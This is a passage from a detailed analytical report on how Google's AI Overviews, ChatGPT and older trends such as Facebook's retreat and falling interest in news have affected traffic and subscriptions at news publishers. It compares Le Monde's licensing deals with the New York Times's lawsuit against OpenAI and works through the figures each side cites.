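The gradual launch of AI Overviews also allows a much larger test. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied visits from search engines to Wikipedia between December 2023 and December 2024. Americans began to see Overviews by default in May 2024, but Germany and France didn't have them that year. So it compared visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions, and did the same for about 530,000 articles with French versions.

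Averages for the German comparison show how the method works:

| Edition | Monthly search visits per article before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The German articles lost visits too, although few of their readers saw an Overview. Without Overviews, the English articles would presumably have kept the same share of their visits as the German ones, about 89%, but they kept about 84%. Dividing the English share by the German share gives 94.5%, so Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5.5%. The same comparison with French articles gives a reduction of 4.8%.

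Someone who looked only at the English articles would have blamed AI for a fall of almost 16%, nearly three times the estimated effect. Publishers can make the same mistake when they compare this year's search traffic with last year's.

The Wikipedia effect is far below 40% for several reasons. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the entire effect came from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. Google also showed Overviews for only some searches in 2024. Google cites Wikipedia more than almost any other site, which may bring some readers back. The 5% effect still amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

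Citations may even help a site on balance. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues that found Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit has a data agreement with Google, and Overviews often link to it. Many newspapers may not benefit in the same way, because Google seldom cites them.

### Breaking news and service content

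Google is much less likely to summarise the day's news than to answer a question about a recipe or a medicine. Newman wrote that Google had largely exempted "hard news", perhaps because of the risk that the AI would make something up. Rimbert also said that Overviews mostly appear for questions whose answers don't go out of date.

In the first large French measurement, The Black Room, a group of four consultants who sell audits of visibility in AI answers, checked 25,000 queries on 9 August. Google showed an AI Overview for 55% of them, according to BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026). The rate was only 21% for news that was no longer breaking, compared with 60% for queries about a person, party or other named subject.

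The 55% is the share of queries in the study that produced an Overview, not the share of all French searches. The consultants chose queries about news and named subjects, and 93% of them were rarely searched. Only 8.4% of the queries with more than 50,000 searches a month had an Overview. The study counted each query once, but a popular query can bring a newspaper thousands of times as many readers as a rare one.

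Smyrnaios measured this more directly by weighting 161 queries by the clicks they brought to three large French news sites. In July, before the launch, 0.3% of those clicks came from queries with an Overview, and by September 19% did. Most of these clicks came from people looking for a brand or a service. Only 2.9% of clicks from informational queries came from queries with an Overview.

Twelve of the 161 queries produced an Overview, and none was about current news. They included the French words for "TV listings", "French toast" and "Eiffel Tower". But "TV listings" alone brought Le Figaro 361,000 clicks in September, more than the 260,000 from its ten biggest informational queries combined. A newspaper can therefore lose a lot of visits, and the advertising income they bring, without losing anyone who was looking for news.

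If Overviews reduce clicks by 40% on the affected informational queries, these three sites would have lost about 2% of their informational clicks. That would explain very little of the 26% fall in French search visits. The true loss is probably larger, because a sample of 161 queries is likely to miss most rare queries. The Black Room found Overviews on 58% of queries with fewer than 5,000 searches a month.

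Sites that depend on practical information could lose a larger share of their visits. For example, if a recipe site gets 70% of its visits from search, and 58% of its queries produce an Overview, a 40% fall in clicks on those queries would reduce its total visits by 16%. Dreyfus said that health, food and car sites may have lost up to 50% of their audience, though he based this on conversations with other publishers. The consent software company Axeptio compared human visits to 5,372 French sites before and after the launch, and found declines in every sector. Tourism, health and finance had the largest declines, according to JDN's *AI Overviews* (2026).

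American data don't show such a clear divide. Digital Content Next, a trade association of large publishers, found that its members' median referrals from Google Search fell by 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. In the worst weeks, news brands lost 16% and other brands 17%, according to EMARKETER's *Google AI Overviews decrease referral traffic as much as 25%*. News brands also publish recipes, reviews and health advice, so a comparison of whole companies can hide a difference between types of article. The figures also include losses from causes other than AI.

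Dreyfus thinks that, for news, AI Overviews work as previews that make people want the full article, much as he believes ChatGPT's extracts do. The Black Room's results make this doubtful for Le Monde, because the newspaper ranks well in ordinary search results but Overviews almost never cite it. Overviews that don't cite Le Monde can't be previews of its reporting, though they could still interest someone in a subject and lead them to a Le Monde link further down the page.

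### Google's reply

Google says that AI Overviews help people ask more complex questions and discover new sites. According to Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, has disputed outside studies of how AI Overviews affect traffic. The company also argues that the clicks publishers lose are low-quality and that the remaining ones are more valuable.

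Agarwal and Sen could test part of Google's claim, because people who didn't see Overviews made extra clicks. If Google is right, those clicks should have led to shorter or less engaged visits, but they found no measurable difference in engagement between the extra clicks and the others. What's New in Publishing's *AI Overviews Cost Publishers 40% of Clicks* concludes that Google's claim is "simply not true".

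That goes a little too far, because the experiment measured engagement, while a publisher may care more about subscriptions, and engaged readers don't always pay. The rise in subscription revenue per search visitor at Piano's customers fits Google's argument, but their total subscription revenue from search still fell. A publisher that lost 40% of its clicks would need the remaining ones to be worth 67% more on average to break even (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67).

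Google could settle much of the argument by publishing how many clicks each publisher gets from searches with and without an AI Overview, which it presumably knows. Since June 2026, Search Console, its free tool for website owners, has shown how often a site appears in the AI features, but not how many people click through from them. GESTE (2026), an association of French online publishers, and two other trade bodies have criticised this omission. Google's refusal to publish the click figures makes its claims about quality hard to accept.

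### Chatbots

Chatbots have probably taken fewer visits from news sites than AI Overviews have from sites that offer practical information, but nobody seems to have directly measured chatbots' effect on news sites. The closest studies are of other websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Padilla and colleagues, which found that people searched less and visited smaller websites less after they started using chatbots. Lyu and colleagues found that, among some popular Wikipedia articles, those that resembled what ChatGPT would write lost more readers after its launch. A chatbot can less easily replace a newspaper's report of this morning's events, because it has to find the report first.

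Referral counts don't measure how many visits news sites have lost to AI, because they include only people who clicked a link. Many ChatGPT users have no link to click. Similarweb found citations in only 6.8% of the chatbot's US answers in May 2026, although that was four times the share a year earlier and many of the answers had nothing to do with current events.

The click rates that Shi and colleagues found among American households allow a rough estimate. For every 1,000 questions people ask ChatGPT instead of Google, websites get about 54 visits rather than 311. They lose 257 visits, or nearly five for every one that ChatGPT sends. At that rate, a newspaper that gets 1% of its visits from ChatGPT would have lost visits equal to about 5% of its traffic.

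The estimate would be too high if many ChatGPT sessions don't replace a search, which is likely, since people also use the chatbot to write emails and code. It would be too low if people click even less often when they ask about the news. It also leaves out readers who used to go straight to a newspaper's homepage and now ask ChatGPT for the news. They could account for some of the 19% fall in French visits from sources other than search, but so could many things unrelated to AI.

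In its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, France's competition authority warned that a single answer from an AI service could in the future satisfy many of the queries that now bring visitors to websites, which could destabilise sites that depend on advertising or subscriptions. To measure the loss of news readers so far, researchers would need browsing records from people before and after they began using a chatbot, and from similar people who never used one.

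## What else explains low readership?

Newspapers were losing readers long before AI could answer questions about the news. The websites of the 50 largest American newspapers lost 36% of their visitors between late 2020 and late 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that period. Interest in news has fallen since then, and younger people increasingly get their news from social media. Dreyfus is therefore right that publishers can't blame AI for most of the decline. But he doesn't seem to have mentioned that newspapers also compete with sites full of machine-written articles, which reached 23 million people in France in April 2026 and got most of their traffic from Google.

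### Visits, readers and subscribers

A visit is one trip to a website, a reader is a person who makes at least one visit in a given period, and a subscriber is someone who pays. Many studies count page views instead, meaning the articles and other pages that people open:

page views = readers × visits per reader × pages per visit

If each of the three terms on the right falls by 18%, page views fall by 45% (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.55), but the newspaper still has 82% of its readers.

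Visits can also jump without any lasting change in readership. *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (Culpepper, 2026) reports that traffic to the Cornell Daily Sun, a student newspaper, spiked by almost 500% in September 2026.

A newspaper can gain subscribers while losing readers, because most readers never pay. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that the largest American newspapers' sites lost 20% of their visitors in 2022. Total weekday circulation fell by 8% that year, but it rose by 12% if it includes the digital subscriptions that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal report separately. Those two newspapers were selling more subscriptions as the industry's audience shrank, much as Le Monde did in the summer of 2026.

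The explanation may be that the people who stop visiting are mostly those who rarely visited. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which summarizes a survey in 48 countries and territories, says this is likely. It also warns that fewer visitors today mean fewer potential subscribers later, so the loss could take some years to affect a newspaper.

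Subscriber numbers can also fall because of pricing. USA Today Co. lost 30% of its subscribers in 2025 but earned 27% more per subscriber, partly because it stopped offering heavy discounts. Its subscription revenue therefore fell by only about 11% (0.70 × 1.27 ≈ 0.89). Many of the subscribers it lost probably left because of the price.

### Print readers and closed newspapers

The oldest losses are in print. American weekday circulation fell from a peak of 63 million in 1984 to about 21 million in 2022. Advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022, which left newspapers with much less money for reporting.

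Many newspapers lost their readers because they closed. Close to 3,500 American newspapers and more than three quarters of the industry's jobs have disappeared since 2005, according to *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025), a report from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026) reports that the number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 in the latest year, the largest increase in at least five years. AI may have hurt some of the papers that closed recently, but it played no part in most of the closures since 2005.

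Newspapers are losing readers and not attracting enough young people to replace them. In France, 12% of people now read news in print each week, less than half the share of ten years ago. *The different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that across 45 countries and territories, 49% of people had at some time read a newspaper every week, but only 27% of that group still did. Among people under 35, only 37% had ever read one weekly.

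News websites and apps did attract young people, and then lost many of them. About 71% of people in both age groups, under and over 35, have used these sites and apps weekly at some time, but the younger group is more likely to have stopped.

### The 45% fall at American newspapers

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, spoke at the Marseille congress in June 2026. He said that the largest newspapers tracked by Comscore, a company that measures web traffic, had lost more than 45% of their traffic on average "as the AI race intensified over the last four years" (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*). *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026), The Audiencers' account of the congress, applied the figure more loosely to "the largest news sites".

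The 45% figure almost certainly comes from Metzger's report, which examined page views at the 100 largest American newspapers that Comscore tracks. Page views had grown at only 11 of them. The figure doesn't cover broadcasters, websites without a newspaper or anything outside the United States. If it is a simple average of the newspapers' percentages, a regional daily counts as much as The New York Times, and total page views may have fallen by more or less than 45%.

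The dates matter more. Metzger's report came out in October 2025, so its four years began in about 2021, roughly a year before ChatGPT existed. The 45% is a single figure for the whole period, but Pew published yearly Comscore figures for 50 of the largest newspapers until 2022:

| October to December | Average monthly visitors per newspaper | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11.6 million | +1% |
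| 2019 | 12.1 million | +5% |
| 2020 | 13.9 million | +14% |
| 2021 | 11.1 million | −20% |
| 2022 | 8.8 million | −20% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI Overviews came later still, so neither can explain the two large falls in the table.

The pandemic and the presidential election in late 2020 drew extra readers to the news, which explains some of the fall in 2021. But by the end of 2021 those readers had gone, and these newspapers already had fewer visitors than in any final quarter from 2016 to 2019. They then lost another fifth of their audience in 2022.

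Pew's figures allow a rough division of the 45%. Suppose that page views at Metzger's 100 newspapers fell in 2022 by as much as visitors did at Pew's 50, and then declined at a steady rate until late 2025:

| Period | Percentage points of the 45 lost |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 to late 2022, before ChatGPT | about 21 |
| Late 2022 to May 2024, before AI Overviews | about 13 |
| May 2024 to late 2025, with AI Overviews | about 11 |

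On these assumptions, three quarters of the fall came before AI Overviews. But the decline may not have been steady. If traffic held level until May 2024 and the rest of the fall came afterwards, the last period would account for about 24 points, or just over half. Americans also spent slightly less time on each visit in 2022 than in 2021, so page views may have fallen faster than visitors that year. That would put more of the loss before ChatGPT.

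Both the 11 points and the 24 are also too high as estimates of Overviews' effect, because whatever drove people away in 2022 probably didn't stop in 2024. Sulzberger acknowledged that the news industry was struggling before AI arrived, but his use of the figure still suggests that AI caused a fall that was well under way without it.

Editor & Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (October 2026) reported that local newspapers' digital audiences were still shrinking sharply.

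### Fewer visits from Facebook

*Some 50 million Americans live in places with either one or zero* (Bauder, 2025) reports that Metzger attributed the 45% fall to traffic that the pandemic had inflated, Facebook's retreat from local news, and generative AI in search engines. The reported explanation didn't specify how much each contributed.

Facebook said in January 2018 that it would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. The newspapers Pew tracked had about as many visitors at the end of that year as at the end of 2017, so the change did little visible damage to large newspapers, though smaller ones may have suffered. Facebook is a more plausible cause of the losses after 2020, but nobody can estimate its share without a count of the visits it sent each year.

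Facebook's decline as a news source is a weaker explanation for the recent fall in traffic to news sites. The Reuters Institute found that 43% of people used Facebook for news in 2026, a recovery after several years of decline. Meta had said in 2025 that it would show more news there. Yet almost every major news site had less traffic than a year earlier, according to figures shown at the Marseille congress.

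One reason may be that people read the post without opening the article. Only 36% of those who get news from social media say they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines. These shares are probably too high. In the same survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through, but American households clicked on a link in only 5.4% of all ChatGPT sessions.

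### People who avoid the news

The share of people who say they sometimes or often avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 42% in 2026. In France it is 37%. The share who say they are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. In France it is 36%.

Over roughly the same time, the share of people who use news organisations' websites and apps each week fell from 63% to 51%. That is a proportional drop of 19%, compared with 22% for interest. The similar drops suggest that lost interest could account for much of the lost readership, but they don't prove it. People may also have lost interest because they stopped going to news sites and now see only scraps of news among other posts.

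Chatbots are a poor explanation for those 12 points. Only 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and there was no increase in France. Of those who do, 38% belong to the survey group most engaged with news, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. The people who now read newspapers less are mostly among the least engaged. Casual users, who have little interest in news and typically look at it once a week, grew from 16% to 25% of those surveyed between 2021 and 2026.

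The most engaged group shrank from 29% to 22%, but its members still use news sites and pay for news about as readily as before. Le Monde needs these committed readers and few others, which helps explain how it can prosper in a country where only about a third of people care much about the news.

### Video and individual creators

Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, used by 54% of people, ahead of television at 52% and news sites at 51%. The networks' overall share has hardly changed since 2020, and they moved into first place because the shares for television and news sites fell. Their lead therefore doesn't show that readers moved from newspapers to TikTok.

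But the share of people who rely on them alone doubled from 6% to 12% between 2020 and 2026. That six-point rise is half the size of the fall in the use of news sites, though some of these people may have given up television rather than a newspaper's website. According to the Reuters Institute, the main source of news for people aged 18 to 24 was publishers' own sites and apps in 2015 and is now social media.

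Newspapers have gained little from the popularity of online news video. In 2026, 77% of people watched news video online each week (61% in France), but only 23% watched it on a news organisation's own site or app, down five points from the year before. A newspaper may have a large audience on YouTube or Instagram that its website traffic doesn't include. Some of the readers who no longer visit its site therefore still follow it on other platforms, although it is harder to sell them a subscription there.

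Individual creators seem to draw fewer readers away from newspapers than publishers fear. About 29% of French people get some news from them, and HugoDécrypte, who makes news videos for young people, ranks seventh among online news brands in the Reuters Institute's French survey. But only 3% say creators meet all their needs for news. Across the whole survey, people who follow creators also use more traditional news than average. Creators may still reduce the time these people spend with newspapers, which would reduce visits without reducing the number of readers.

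### Few people pay

In 20 countries where paywalls are common, 17% of people pay for online news, almost the same as in 2025 (18%). In France, 12% pay, one point more than a year earlier, but the change is not statistically significant. There is no sign yet that AI answers have made French people less willing to pay.

Traditional newspapers get only part of this small market. Of the French people who pay, 39% pay a traditional news organisation, or about 5% of everyone surveyed in France. The average across the 20 countries is 56% of those who pay. Many other French payers support newer sites such as the investigative outlet Mediapart, which has nearly 260,000 subscribers. PMP Strategy's *Etude sur le modèle économique de l’information en France* (2026), which Arcom and France's culture ministry commissioned, found that most French people use more than nine online news brands. Hardly anyone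 will pay for nine subscriptions, so a newspaper can be widely read and still have few subscribers.

Reluctance to pay explains low subscriber numbers much better than it explains low readership, though it can reduce readership indirectly. A newspaper with a paywall will lose some casual readers, and one that stays free may not earn enough to keep its reporters.

### Sites full of machine-written articles

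The French technology publication Next has identified nearly 15,000 news sites whose articles are mostly generated by AI. With GESTE and the audience measurement company Médiamétrie, it studied 232 of them that were either among the top 1,000 sites on Google Discover or recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN.

AI-generated news sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). That was up 46% from 15.7 million in October 2025, though part of the rise may reflect a longer list of sites. Google supplied more than 60% of their traffic and Meta 17%. Most visitors were over 50, and many were over 65.

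Dreyfus's word "scapegoat" doesn't fit these sites well, because they use AI to produce articles cheaply and compete with newspapers for the same places in Discover. A newspaper that loses a place to an AI-written article sees only that Google is sending it fewer visits, and may blame a change in Google's ranking or in readers' tastes. AI could therefore be responsible for some lost visits that have nothing to do with chatbots or AI Overviews.

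The number of visits lost this way is unknown, and 23 million is a poor guide to it. The figure includes anyone who opened a single page in a month, perhaps by accident, and visitors looked at only a third as many pages on average as visitors to traditional media did. Some visitors wouldn't have opened a newspaper article instead. People also wrote cheaply produced articles to attract clicks before AI could, so part of this traffic would have gone to similar sites anyway. Google also shares responsibility, because it decides what Discover shows.

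Le Monde has less to lose from this competition than a free site does. If one Discover visit in 10,000 ends in a subscription, as guessed earlier for Le Monde, losing 100,000 visits means ten fewer subscribers. A site funded by advertising loses the income from all 100,000.

### Which losses have a known cause?

The dates rule out AI answers as a cause of the American losses between 2020 and 2022. After that, the causes overlap. Someone who grows tired of politics may watch more videos, open fewer newsletters and settle for Google's summary when they look something up. The Reuters Institute's survey can't separate these effects, because it samples different people each year and so can't track where a lapsed reader went.

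Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, told investors that its visits from Google Discover fell by 46% in the second half of 2025 because Discover was giving priority to video and posts by ordinary users. If so, that loss came from a change in Google's feed rather than from AI answers.

The mix of traffic also suggests a cause broader than AI Overviews. If a site gets 40% of its visits from search and loses 30% of those but no others, search's share falls to about 32% (28 ÷ 88). Press Gazette found that the mix had not changed drastically at most of the 50 biggest news sites by July 2026. Direct visits had become a larger share at 11 of the top 20, as a loss of search traffic would produce, but not at the other nine. Visits from search and from elsewhere have probably been falling together at many large sites.

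The French decline that appears to begin in April 2026 may have started earlier. Local elections in March brought news sites much more traffic than usual, which could have hidden a fall already under way. If so, even more of the loss came before AI Overviews.

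## Could other publishers repeat Le Monde's results?

A few large newspapers that sell subscriptions could probably repeat some of Le Monde's results, but most publishers couldn't. Visitors from ChatGPT may be 13 times as likely to subscribe as visitors from Google, but that doesn't help a site that has no subscriptions to sell. A local paper that does sell them may get so few visitors from ChatGPT that even a high conversion rate brings only a handful of subscribers. AI companies also tend to offer contracts to large publishers.

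### What a publisher needs

To profit from a small number of keen visitors, a publisher needs a way to collect money from them. For most newspapers that means a paywall. The Guardian leaves its articles free and asks readers for money instead. It has £125 million in recurring income from readers, according to *Same Diagnosis, Seven Different Cures* (Rahim, 2026). Few newspapers have readers loyal enough for that.

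A well-known name helps because people seem more willing to click on a newspaper they recognise, and are unlikely to pay on their first visit to one they have never heard of. Original reporting matters because anyone who wants to read a whole investigation has to go to the newspaper that did it. ChatGPT can take the facts of a rewritten agency story from dozens of sites, so nobody needs to visit any particular one.

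A contract with an AI company is less necessary for winning subscribers. The New York Times gets more referrals from AI services than any other news publisher, even though it is suing OpenAI. At the sites Microsoft Clarity studied, most of which presumably had no contract, visitors from AI services subscribed at a higher rate than visitors from search engines. The most reliable benefit of a contract is the fee.

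Several newspapers in one country can't all do as well as Le Monde. Dreyfus estimates that it gets 70 of every 100 new digital subscribers in France, where only 12% of people pay for online news. If ChatGPT mostly helps people choose a newspaper after they have decided to pay for one, some of Le Monde's new subscribers would otherwise have subscribed to a rival. Dreyfus told Brooker that news subscribers are now a "niche audience", so he looks for growth abroad and in bundles with non-media companies.

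### Three sites that lose the same number of visits

Three hypothetical sites each get 1 million visits a month, 400,000 of them from Google Search. AI answers then cut search visits by 30%, so each site loses 120,000 visits a month. Every visit earns 2 cents from advertising, and a new subscriber pays €144 in the first year. At the two sites that sell subscriptions, a visit from ChatGPT is 13 times as likely to lead to a subscription as a visit from Google Search.

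The national daily turns 0.1% of its search visits into subscriptions, and the local paper 0.05%. The free site's only revenue is from advertising. ChatGPT sends 10,000 visits a month to the national daily and the free site, but only 2,000 to the local paper, which it seldom cites.

| Monthly change | National daily | Free site | Local paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers lost from Google Search | 120 | none | 60 |
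| Subscribers gained from ChatGPT | 130 | none | 13 |
| Subscription income | +€1,440 | none | −€6,768 |
| Advertising income | −€2,200 | −€2,200 | −€2,360 |
| Total, as a share of earlier income from search visitors | −1% | −28% | −25% |

(Before the loss, search visitors brought in €65,600 a month at the national daily, €8,000 at the free site and €36,800 at the local paper.)

A newspaper keeps gaining the same number of new subscribers if ChatGPT sends it one visit for every 13 it loses from Google Search, whatever its conversion rate. A paper that loses 120,000 visits therefore needs about 9,200 from ChatGPT. The national daily gets slightly more than this, and the local paper gets far fewer. The free site would need 120,000 visits from ChatGPT, because it earns 2 cents from each visitor whether they come from Google or ChatGPT.

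The example may underestimate how well the newspapers would do, because it assumes that the lost visitors would have subscribed as often as the rest. At Piano's customers, subscription revenue from search fell less than half as much as search traffic. If the newspapers' losses followed that proportion, the national daily would gain 13% and the local paper would lose 12%, while the free site would still lose 28%.

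But the example's assumptions favor ChatGPT. If half of the 130 subscribers would have signed up anyway, the national daily would lose 15%. With a multiple of 5, the top of the Washington Post's range, ChatGPT would bring it only 50 subscribers.

Most sites of this size also get far fewer than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT. Digiday, citing TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access to their sites, reported that AI tools supply about 0.12% of publishers' referrals. For a site with 1 million monthly visits, that would mean at most 1,200 visits from AI tools. Even with a multiple of 13, those visits would bring the national daily about 16 subscribers, compared with the 120 it loses.

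Small publishers, those with fewer than 10,000 page views a day, have lost the largest share of their search visits, according to Chartbeat figures in Axios. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, found that after people started using chatbots, their visits to the 500 most popular websites did not drop significantly, but their visits to some 4.5 million mostly small sites fell by 41.8%. A local paper is probably one of those smaller sites. A site with recipes or health advice may lose even more, since Google shows AI Overviews mainly for practical questions.

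Higher advertising prices have given free sites some relief. Ad requests from publishers' pages in the United States and Britain fell by up to 40% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digiday's *Publisher ad supply fell by up to 40% in Q2*, but advertisers' spending fell less because prices rose. Prices would have to rise by two thirds to fully offset a 40% fall.

Free sites can also look for readers elsewhere. What's New in Publishing reported that the British celebrity magazine Hello! increased its page views on services such as Apple News and MSN by between 33% and 102% over six months. Such growth can replace lost advertising income, but it leaves the magazine dependent on several other companies' apps.

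### The case for signing

Dreyfus told Brooker that Le Monde's AI contracts had brought in new revenue, made the newspaper more visible in AI answers and won it new subscribers. He didn't see "any drawbacks so far". The revenue would be the easiest benefit for another publisher to copy, because a fixed fee doesn't depend on how many people click.

A fee could therefore matter more to a free site than to Le Monde. People Inc., whose magazine websites are mostly free, has what one of its executives calls a "flat access deal" with Meta. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the company had $52.7 million in licensing and other revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that it named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors.

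Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, has since signed with Meta too. David Buttle, the consultant who helped design the publishers' group SPUR, thinks product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. So although publishers of practical articles stand to lose the most search visits, they may also have the articles that AI companies most want to license. But People Inc. and Condé Nast are very large, and a small recipe site has little chance of a similar contract.

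Local newspapers have mostly received a different kind of help. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI started with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism in 2024. The programme gives grants, engineering support and AI credits to large city newspapers, including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times. OpenAI also paid for Axios to open local newsletters in more cities. Grants can pay for staff, while AI credits only make OpenAI's own products cheaper, and neither gives a local paper a lasting income from its articles.

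Dreyfus is worried that so few French publishers have signed. He told Brooker that he wants competitors that can afford to hire journalists, and that he would have "a market issue" if only Le Monde could. Market leaders don't usually want stronger competitors, and more deals may hurt Le Monde. A chatbot's answer has room for only a few links, so if Le Figaro also signed with OpenAI, ChatGPT might cite Le Monde less often.

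However, his competitors can't sign unless an AI company makes them an offer, and OpenAI has only about 20 agreements with publishers. Meta may be a better prospect. It is taking its AI assistant, Muse, to more countries, and Davies points out that users in each new country will ask about local news, sport and politics.

### The case for fighting

A. G. Sulzberger of the New York Times argued in Marseille that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity but take the articles they need without consent or payment. He said this happens again every day, when chatbots look up new reporting to answer questions. Private investors put nearly $350 billion into American AI in 2025. Sulzberger estimated that less than 0.5% of that, or under $1.75 billion, goes to the people and companies whose work the models use. He based this on the few deals with known values, so the true share could be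 quite different.

He also said that AI answers replace visits to newspapers, and that people who can get a newspaper's reporting free from a chatbot have less reason to subscribe. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, seems to have shared this concern. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he called AI products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers in internal messages that became public in September 2026. This is an executive's opinion rather than a count of lost readers, but it carries some weight because it hurts his own company's case.

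The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Perplexity two years later. In the OpenAI case, both sides have asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but he had not decided by early November 2026. OpenAI says that training models on articles is "fair use", an exception in American copyright law that lets people use protected work without permission in some circumstances. The US Justice Department agrees, and told the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

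The dispute also covers how chatbots use articles in their answers. In a filing reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. This distinction matters to newspapers because a chatbot has to look up today's reporting to answer questions about events that happened after its model was trained. If the court drew the line where Wikimedia does, OpenAI could train on old articles for free but would still need permission to reproduce new ones.

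Few publishers could afford to sue as the Times did, a point Sulzberger acknowledged. By June 2026 the lawsuit had cost the Times over $20 million, more than the Le Monde group's pre-tax profit for 2024. Signing a deal may be the only realistic choice for a publisher of Le Monde's size, even if its chief executive agreed with everything Sulzberger said.

### Where the 96% comes from

Sulzberger also said, citing "one study", that AI models refer people to other sites at a rate 96% below Google's. The number matches a TollBit report on the last quarter of 2024, which Goodwin summarised in *As AI scraping surges, AI search traffic fails to follow*. The click-through rate was 8.63% for Google Search, 0.74% for AI search engines (91% lower) and 0.33% for AI chatbots (96% lower).

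Like Dreyfus's 13, the 96% compares rates rather than totals. The Audiencers makes this a little unclear when it writes, in its summary of the speech, that AI models "send 96% less referral traffic". Goodwin noted that TollBit's report had no methods section, so it isn't clear how many sites the figures cover. TollBit also earns money when publishers charge AI companies, so it benefits if publishers conclude that they won't earn enough from clicks.

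The two men's figures can both be right. If Google and a chatbot each showed links to a newspaper 1,000 times, about 86 people would click through from Google and 3 from the chatbot, at TollBit's rates. If the chatbot's visitors were 13 times as likely to subscribe, it would bring in about half as many subscribers as Google (0.33 × 13 ÷ 8.63 ≈ 0.5). At TollBit's rate for AI search engines, it would bring in 11% more than Google. Goodwin mentions ChatGPT as an AI search engine, but TollBit may have counted some of its answers as a chatbot's.

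Sulzberger could have made a stronger argument with more recent data. Citing a later TollBit study, Digiday reported that the click-through rate from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth, and that Google sent publishers 678 visitors for every one from an AI tool. At that ratio, even if visitors from AI tools were 13 times as likely to subscribe as visitors from Google, a publisher would gain only about 2 subscribers from AI for every 100 from Google. Le Monde probably does better, and ChatGPT's links have brought more clicks since May 2026.

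The click-through rate from AI tools also fell sharply for publishers with licensing agreements. It was 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025, about the same as Google's a few months earlier, but only 1.33% in the fourth. That was still about five times the average for all sites. Some of this advantage may come from the contracts and some from the fame of the publishers that get them.

### Where Dreyfus and Sulzberger disagree

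Both are willing to license articles. The Times has an agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, that lets the company show summaries and short excerpts and train its models on the newspaper's work. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that this is the newspaper's only AI licence. In September the Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said any further agreement must include the newspaper's permission, control over how AI companies use its work, and fair and sustainable payment (Katz, 2026, in *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*). Sulzberger called licensing "reasonable" in Marseille and advised publishers to ask whether an offer comes close to fair value.

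Both men also want readers to come directly to their newspapers, and both use AI at work. Sulzberger told publishers to be "a destination first" and to concentrate on original reporting. Dreyfus has taken a similar approach at Le Monde, whose apps bring in more than a third of the group's traffic.

Dreyfus and Sulzberger disagree mainly about how an AI answer affects a potential subscriber. Dreyfus thinks a short extract makes people want the full article, while Sulzberger thinks the answer often takes its place. Both can be right about different readers, so the question is which effect is larger. Dreyfus has published ratios but no totals, and Sulzberger gave no figure for subscribers the Times had lost to AI. The three-group experiment described earlier would help answer the question.

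They also disagree about acting together. Dreyfus rejected SPUR because he thinks collective bargaining is too slow, but the group is trying to agree common standards for licences, and its members still sign their own. Members include The Times, which joined in October, and the French publisher CMA Media. The Guardian, which helped found the group, and The Atlantic, which also joined in October, both have contracts with OpenAI, so Le Monde could probably join without giving up any of its three agreements.

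Publishers who sign agreements with AI companies and those who sue them help each other. Buttle believes that AI companies pay publishers to avoid lawsuits. If he is right, the Times's lawsuit has raised the price of Le Monde's articles. He also told Digiday that these deals show that journalism "has a market price". The agreements can therefore help the Times show what its articles are worth and argue that OpenAI harmed an existing market by copying without payment.

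### Depending on ChatGPT

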